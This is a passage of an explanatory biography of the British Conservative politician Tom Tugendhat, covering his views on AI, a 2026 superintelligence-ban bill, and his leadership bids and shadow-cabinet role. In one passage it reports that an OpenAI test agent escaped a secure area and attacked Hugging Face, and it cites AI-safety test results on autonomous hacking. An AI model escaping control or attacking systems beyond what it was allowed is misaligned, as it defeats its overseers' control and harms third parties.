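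Around this time, Tugendhat also warned that AI was moving too fast for even Parliament's "finest clerks" to regulate, according to *AI is a Pandora's box*, a PoliticsHome article by Tobias Ellwood, then the Conservative chair of the Defence Committee. Ellwood drew nearly the opposite conclusion and called for urgent international regulation.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and the AI Safety Summit

In 2023 Dan Jarvis, then Labour's shadow security minister, asked in writing whether the government would prohibit the promotion of chatbots built to encourage terrorism. A chatbot had already encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail in his plan to kill the Queen, before he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021.

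In his reply, which Trendall quoted at length in *Terrorism*, Tugendhat neither promised a ban nor ruled one out. He said that "rapid work" was under way to understand the risks, that the Home Office regularly talked to AI companies about building in safeguards, and that it was consulting the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, the lawyer who advises on whether terrorism law works. He looked forward to the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak was about to host at Bletchley Park.

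On 31 October, the eve of the summit, Tugendhat gave his *Fraud and AI* speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Its subject was much closer to his own brief. He described FraudGPT, a chatbot on sale on the dark web whose sellers claimed it could write convincing emails in a bank's format and suggest where to put the malicious link. He was mainly concerned that one person with such a tool might run as many scams as an organised gang. He admitted that a fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket had fooled him.

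Tugendhat also cited Slovakia, where a fake recording in which a leading politician seemed to discuss rigging the vote had spread just before the election that September. He said hundreds of thousands of people had heard it and nobody knew how many votes it had changed. The politician's party lost by about five percentage points, so the recording alone probably didn't decide the result. Tugendhat also said that relatively few AI-powered scams had come to light so far.

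He ended with three questions for the summit, which he did not answer: how to build AI models that resist criminal use, how to use AI to find and remove harmful content quickly, and what governments should do together to balance growth with safety. He repeated that the genie was out of the bottle, but did not mention AGI or the alignment mission he had called for in April.

### What he enacted on AI

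Tugendhat took no law specifically about AI through Parliament. The technology department, not the Home Office, was in charge of AI policy, including the summit and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Sunak announced the institute about a week before the summit and launched it there.

Some of the laws he worked on apply to AI. Someone who makes a deepfake for a foreign state to mislead British voters may well be committing foreign interference under the National Security Act, whatever software they used. The Online Safety Act, another department's law, covers fraudulent posts whether or not a person wrote them. The plan to seize criminals' domains went into a Criminal Justice Bill, which fell when Sunak called the 2024 election. He had no budget or legal powers on alignment, which he had called a national mission, and none of his measures dealt with it.

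### AI in his writing since 2024

Since leaving office, Tugendhat has written about AI mainly as a tool of war and repression. In June 2025, after Ukraine had used cheap drones to destroy Russian bombers deep inside Russia, he urged Britain to adopt drones and AI much faster. In another article that month, reprinted on his website, he wrote that only China had the industry to produce drones on a vast scale and combine them with AI targeting. He also thought export controls became "meaningless" once people could send a critical technology as a data file, which is close to his 2023 point about laws against maths. In May 2025, reviewing a book on Xinjiang, he called the region a test run for "a surveillance state powered by AI".

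### The cyber forecast in 2026

The forecast about cyberattacks has held up well. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Tugendhat had similarly said in Belfast that a few simple steps could stop the vast majority of attacks. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

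A test by the AI Security Institute bears more directly on the "hunt" for weaknesses. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to break into. Even so, the newer model's median cost was only $168, for work that once needed a skilled team. Tugendhat was right, though he gave no date and many specialists expected the same thing.

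### The futility of a halt, and Sobel's bill

His claim that nobody can stop AI is harder to judge. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the ban would cover systems able to seriously damage national security because they could circumvent or overpower the human authorities. Breaking the ban would be a crime, and the government would have to seek a worldwide one. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government refused. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

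Tugendhat said people must be confident of controlling AGI before it arrives. Sobel started from a similar concern, telling MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and concluded that nobody should build it until they do. He had some recent evidence, because in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Ahmed wrote in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that the agent had reportedly been out for a week before OpenAI noticed. Sobel also wanted ministers to have a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, but argued in an article for PoliticsHome that this would not be enough on its own.

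Tugendhat's point about maths is weaker against ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* than against a halt to all AI. The bill would not restrict most AI, and training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which inspectors can find. The bill includes powers to monitor this work as well as ban it. But its definition is a problem, because regulators would have to judge what a system could do before it was finished.

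Tugendhat's argument about rivals has held up better. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, so a ban in Britain alone would stop very little. The bill's supporters want Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also favours using the presidency to lead on global safeguards, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. A treaty that both countries kept to would largely answer Tugendhat's objection, but none exists, and he didn't discuss the possibility of one in 2023.

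Tugendhat does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Stan does not name him among the signatories of the letter to Burnham. He was also not among the supporters listed in May 2026 on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, not a ban. That list included several Conservatives, among them Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. This is only weak evidence that Tugendhat opposes the bill, because he had joined the shadow cabinet eight days before Sobel introduced it, and frontbenchers seldom sign backbench campaigns that their party has not endorsed.

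## The leadership bids of 2022 and 2024, and the return to the front bench

Tugendhat has stood for the Conservative leadership twice. He first stood in July 2022, shortly before he became a minister, in a contest whose winner became prime minister. He stood again in 2024, after his party had lost power and was left with 121 MPs. Conservative MPs eliminated him in the third ballot both times, so party members never had the chance to vote for him.

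### How the Conservatives choose a leader

In a Conservative leadership contest, the party's MPs narrow the candidates, who must be MPs themselves, to two, and party members then choose between them. According to the House of Commons Library, the 1922 Committee, which represents backbench Conservative MPs, sets the rules for the MPs' stage in consultation with the party's board and announces them for each contest. MPs usually vote in a series of secret ballots, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out after each one.

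An article in The Conversation during the 2022 contest compared these ballots to two "primaries", one for centrists and one for right-wingers, because when a candidate drops out, their votes generally stay on the same wing of the party. Most people placed Tugendhat on the centrist wing. If the comparison is right, his main rivals were Rishi Sunak in 2022 and James Cleverly in 2024, rather than the candidates he disagreed with most.

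In 2022 each candidate needed nominations from 20 MPs to enter the contest, and then at least 30 votes in the first ballot to stay in. Because the party was choosing a prime minister, MPs held all five ballots in about a week, according to the Institute for Government's *Conservative Party leadership contest 2022*.

In 2024 the party had about a third as many MPs as in 2022, so candidates needed only ten nominations to stand. The Institute for Government's *2024 Conservative Party leadership contest* explains that MPs voted twice in early September and twice in October, with the party conference in between. The last four candidates each spoke there and had to pay the party £50,000 to stay in the contest. A candidate could therefore gain or lose a lot of support between the second and third ballots.

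### The votes

| Ballot | 2022 votes | Share of 358 MPs | 2024 votes | Share of 121 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 | 10.3% | 17 | 14.0% |
| Second | 32 | 8.9% | 21 | 17.4% |
| Third | 31 | 8.7% | 20 | 16.5% |

Tugendhat had his best result of the 2022 leadership contest in the first ballot. The New Daily's *Former chancellor tops first round of leadership contest to replace Boris Johnson* (2022) gives him 37 votes, which put him fifth of eight. Jeremy Hunt and Nadhim Zahawi then dropped out, and the 43 MPs who had backed them needed another candidate, but Tugendhat lost five votes in the next ballot.

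An Opinium poll found that viewers thought Tugendhat had performed best in the first televised debate, on 15 July. Three days later, he won 31 votes from MPs and finished last of five, 27 behind Kemi Badenoch, according to ITV News' *Tom Tugendhat eliminated from Tory leadership race as candidates whittled down* (2022).

In 2024 he began in fourth place out of six and drew level with Cleverly in the second ballot, on 21 votes. Cleverly then gave the most successful speech of the party conference and rose to 39 votes in the next ballot. Tugendhat fell to 20, ten behind Badenoch, and was eliminated (PoliticsHome, *Tom Tugendhat Knocked Out Of Tory Leadership Race*). Mel Stride, whose 16 supporters needed a new candidate, had endorsed Cleverly. The ballot was secret, but most of Stride's supporters probably followed him.

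The share of Conservative MPs backing Tugendhat in his final ballot nearly doubled, from 8.7% in 2022 to 16.5% in 2024, although 11 fewer MPs voted for him. Part of the rise came from having fewer candidates. If MPs had divided evenly in the third ballot, each candidate would have received about 71 votes in 2022 and 30 in 2024. Tugendhat received 43% of that number in 2022 and 67% in 2024, so he improved, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

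The comparison can't show that his colleagues had changed their minds about him. Most of the MPs who voted in 2022 had left Parliament by 2024, including some of his best-known supporters, and with only 121 Conservative MPs, each vote was worth almost a full percentage point. He might well have lost among the party members anyway, as a YouGov poll of them in late September 2024 had him losing to each of his three remaining rivals.

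### 2022: tanks, tax cuts and no ministerial experience

Tugendhat had never been a minister when he entered the 2022 contest. His rivals included a former chancellor, the foreign secretary and a former health secretary. On his lack of ministerial experience, he said that being prime minister was "not a management job" but was about having a vision. He had an advantage over most of his rivals that summer because he had never served under Boris Johnson and had criticised him openly.

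His main promise was to raise defence spending to 3% of GDP. Hughes (2022), in *Tom Tugendhat says Tory leadership contest cannot be ‘knife fight’*, quotes him saying that "security always comes before spreadsheets". In 2015 he had been wary of setting the defence budget as a share of GDP, but Russia had since invaded Ukraine. The pledge did little to distinguish him from his rivals, because Hunt had made the same one the day before Tugendhat's launch, as Wingate (2022) reported in *Jeremy Hunt pledges defence spending hike to 3% of GDP*, and Liz Truss promised 3% by 2030.

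It would also have been expensive. The Royal United Services Institute's *From Famine to Feast?* estimated that Truss's version would cost about £157 billion more than planned over eight years, the biggest increase since the early 1950s. Tugendhat also wanted to reverse a rise in National Insurance, a tax on earnings, and cut fuel duty. The money would have had to come from faster growth, borrowing or cuts elsewhere.

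Tugendhat supported keeping the government's plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, but opposed leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights had stopped the first flight to Rwanda a month earlier, and Suella Braverman, another candidate, wanted to leave the convention for that reason.

After Tugendhat's defeat, Truss tried to win over his supporters with her plans for defence and her tough line on Russia and China, according to The Independent. He later endorsed her over Sunak. This surprised people who saw him as a centrist, but ConservativeHome, a website for party activists, pointed out in 2024 that he and Truss had agreed about National Insurance and, more importantly, about foreign policy. He had argued that her experience as foreign secretary gave her a "huge advantage". Truss went on to give him his first ministerial job. When she resigned that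 October, he backed Sunak.

### The call for more defence money, March 2024

As Security Minister, Tugendhat kept arguing for a bigger defence budget, at first in private. In March 2024 he and Anne-Marie Trevelyan, a Foreign Office minister who had proposed him for leader in 2022, publicly urged Sunak to raise it to 2.5% of GDP. This clearly breached the convention that ministers defend government policy in public, whatever they say in private.

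Trevelyan defended it in PoliticsHome's *"Duracell Bunny" Tom Tugendhat*, a profile from the 2024 contest. She said she and Tugendhat had tried for months to persuade Downing Street and the Treasury, got nowhere, and decided "we're going to have to scream". In April, Sunak promised to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2030. Former defence secretaries and others had also been pressing him, so it is hard to say how much difference the two ministers made.

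### 2024: the ECHR and the migration cap

Tugendhat repeated the 3% pledge in 2024, as did Cleverly. Tugendhat also promised to cap net migration at 100,000 a year, citing pressure on housing, infrastructure and public services. Net migration, the number of people who come to live in the country minus the number who leave, was then officially estimated at 685,000 for 2023. David Cameron's government had set a similar target in 2010 and never met it, partly because ministers can refuse visas but have little control over how many people emigrate.

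Tugendhat's bigger change was on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). He told The Daily Telegraph that he wanted to reform the convention rather than leave it, but that he was "prepared to leave" because he couldn't promise that reform would succeed. As recently as October 2023 he had warned that withdrawal would cause trouble for Britain's post-Brexit arrangements in Northern Ireland and for the Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the violence there and relies on the convention.

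Some colleagues suspected that he was moving right to win votes. His reputation as a moderate, or "One Nation", Conservative had hurt him in 2022. He had also voted to remain in the EU and said he did not regret it. ConservativeHome accused him of "playing footsie around the ECHR". It compared this to Cameron's 2005 promise to take the party out of the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, which earned Cameron a hearing from the right. It also said, partly as praise, that Tugendhat was self-aware enough to "retune his instincts" to the party's mood.

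His supporters replied that his doubts about the court were not new. PoliticsHome's profile noted that in 2015 and 2016 he had objected to legal action against British soldiers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, and had written the Policy Exchange reports on the subject.

That is true, but it answers only part of the charge. The reports recommended that Britain suspend parts of the convention during military operations abroad, which only a member country can do. In 2022 and 2023, long after those reports and after the Rwanda flight had been stopped, Tugendhat still opposed leaving. The problems he had raised about Northern Ireland also remained in the summer of 2024. But by then the Conservatives had lost an election, with many of their voters going to Reform UK, which wanted to leave the convention, and he was running against Robert Jenrick, who also wanted to leave. Electoral pressure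 probably explains the timing better than the old reports do, although a politician can sincerely change his mind after such a defeat.

The centrist label was never very accurate. Tugendhat had opposed Covid passports, named Ronald Reagan as his political hero and attracted supporters from both wings of the party, including Damian Green, a former chair of the One Nation group, and Steve Baker, a leading Brexiteer. Neither was still an MP by the 2024 ballots, which limited how much they could help him.

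His lack of experience was less of a problem than in 2022, but he was still the only one of the six candidates who had never been a secretary of state. PoliticsHome also quoted an unnamed minister who had worked with him and found him sometimes "lazy in his preparation", with an air of "posh confidence". In the same article, Trevelyan called him a team player who always looked for a workable solution.

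### Out of the front bench and back

Sunak had made Tugendhat Shadow Security Minister after the general election, opposite his old army friend Dan Jarvis. He held the job for four months, until Badenoch won the leadership on 2 November 2024 and left him out of her team. He returned to the backbenches for the first time since 2022. He became a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington that specialises in foreign policy and defence, and continued to write about China, Russia and the changing nature of war.

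Badenoch brought him back to the front bench on 31 August 2026 as Shadow Foreign Secretary, replacing Priti Patel. Harpin (2026), in *Badenoch appoints Tugendhat as shadow foreign secretary in reshuffle*, described him as one of the most outspoken critics of the Iranian government, which had imposed sanctions on him in 2022. The job is more senior within the party than Security Minister but has far less power. He shadows the Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband.

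As a member of the shadow cabinet, he was also expected to support a firmer policy on the ECHR than his own. In October 2025 Badenoch had committed the party to leaving the convention.

### Israel, Iran and "strongmen and deals"

His first dispute in the new job was over Israel. In September 2026 the government was preparing sanctions over Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, after Israel moved ahead with a settlement that critics feared would prevent a connected Palestinian state. *Israel sanctions could threaten British security, shadow foreign secretary warns* (Rocker, 2026) reports Tugendhat's argument that the measures could make terrorist attacks in Britain harder to prevent. He said that while he was Security Minister, Israeli intelligence had helped to stop "a lot of incidents". He also accused Labour of putting "electoral politics above national security".

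Tugendhat was in a position to know about the intelligence, though outsiders can't check what he said. His argument that Israel would share less of it because of sanctions on settlements is weaker. Israel had threatened to retaliate, but it also has its own reasons to work with Britain, particularly against Iran. The Foreign Office replied only that the relationship rested on decades of co-operation. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, reportedly rejected the suggestion that pressure inside Labour was driving the policy.

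Tugendhat set out a broader view at the Conservative conference on 6 October, quoting Sir Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, as having told him that "strongmen and deals" would now shape international relations, not rules and multilateral institutions (Bell-Cross, 2026, *Tugendhat blasts Miliband’s ‘virtue signalling’ over intelligence sharing*). He criticised Miliband for shaking hands with Iran's foreign minister while, he said, Iran was planning attacks in Britain, and for tying Britain's energy supply to China instead of using North Sea oil and gas. He also complained that many Foreign Office officials had behaved as if they worked for an international charity and had forgotten that treaties were meant to make Britain stronger.

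He also said that for 20 years Britain had wrongly believed that "trade would tame tyrants" and that it could save money on defence. He had made much the same point in his warnings about China and Russia since 2018. His praise that year for Saudi Arabia's new place in the world economy is less consistent with this argument.

### The Hamas remark

On 12 November 2026 Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, told MPs that Britain would give Unicef another £5 million for Gaza, where there had been flooding. He called Israel's blockade of aid "shameful". Tugendhat replied that he shared the House's horror at the suffering, but he concentrated on Hamas, the armed Islamist group. He accused it of controlling food and building tunnels for war while keeping civilians out of them.

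When Melanie Ward, a Scotland Office minister, shook her head, Tugendhat responded, "If she wants to side with Hamas, she's welcome to" (Self, 2026, *‘Shame!’: Row erupts after Tugendhat accuses minister of ‘siding with Hamas’*). He added that if she wanted to stand with the Palestinian people, she should recognise what Hamas had done. Labour MPs shouted "shame", and the deputy speaker, Nusrat Ghani, told both sides to calm down. Ward had run the charity Medical Aid for Palestinians until 2024, and had resigned from a junior government role in May 2026, partly over Gaza.

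Tugendhat then said that Hamas's guilt did not make Israel innocent. He condemned "unnecessary Israeli restrictions" on aid, as well as Egypt's closure of Gaza's southern border, and said Hamas's leaders had turned aid into a weapon. Doughty asked him to consider withdrawing his comments, said nobody on the government side had any sympathy for Hamas, and complained that Tugendhat had not said how to relieve the suffering. Labour, Liberal Democrat and independent MPs also criticised him. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat, accused him of trying to score "cheap political points".

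Tugendhat had no evidence that Ward supported Hamas. She had only shaken her head, and she may have been objecting to how little he had said about the blockade. In his defence, he had criticised Israel as well as Hamas. But he had still not withdrawn the remark at the end of the session, when the Labour MP Sarah Smith raised a point of order and called it "a disgraceful slur".
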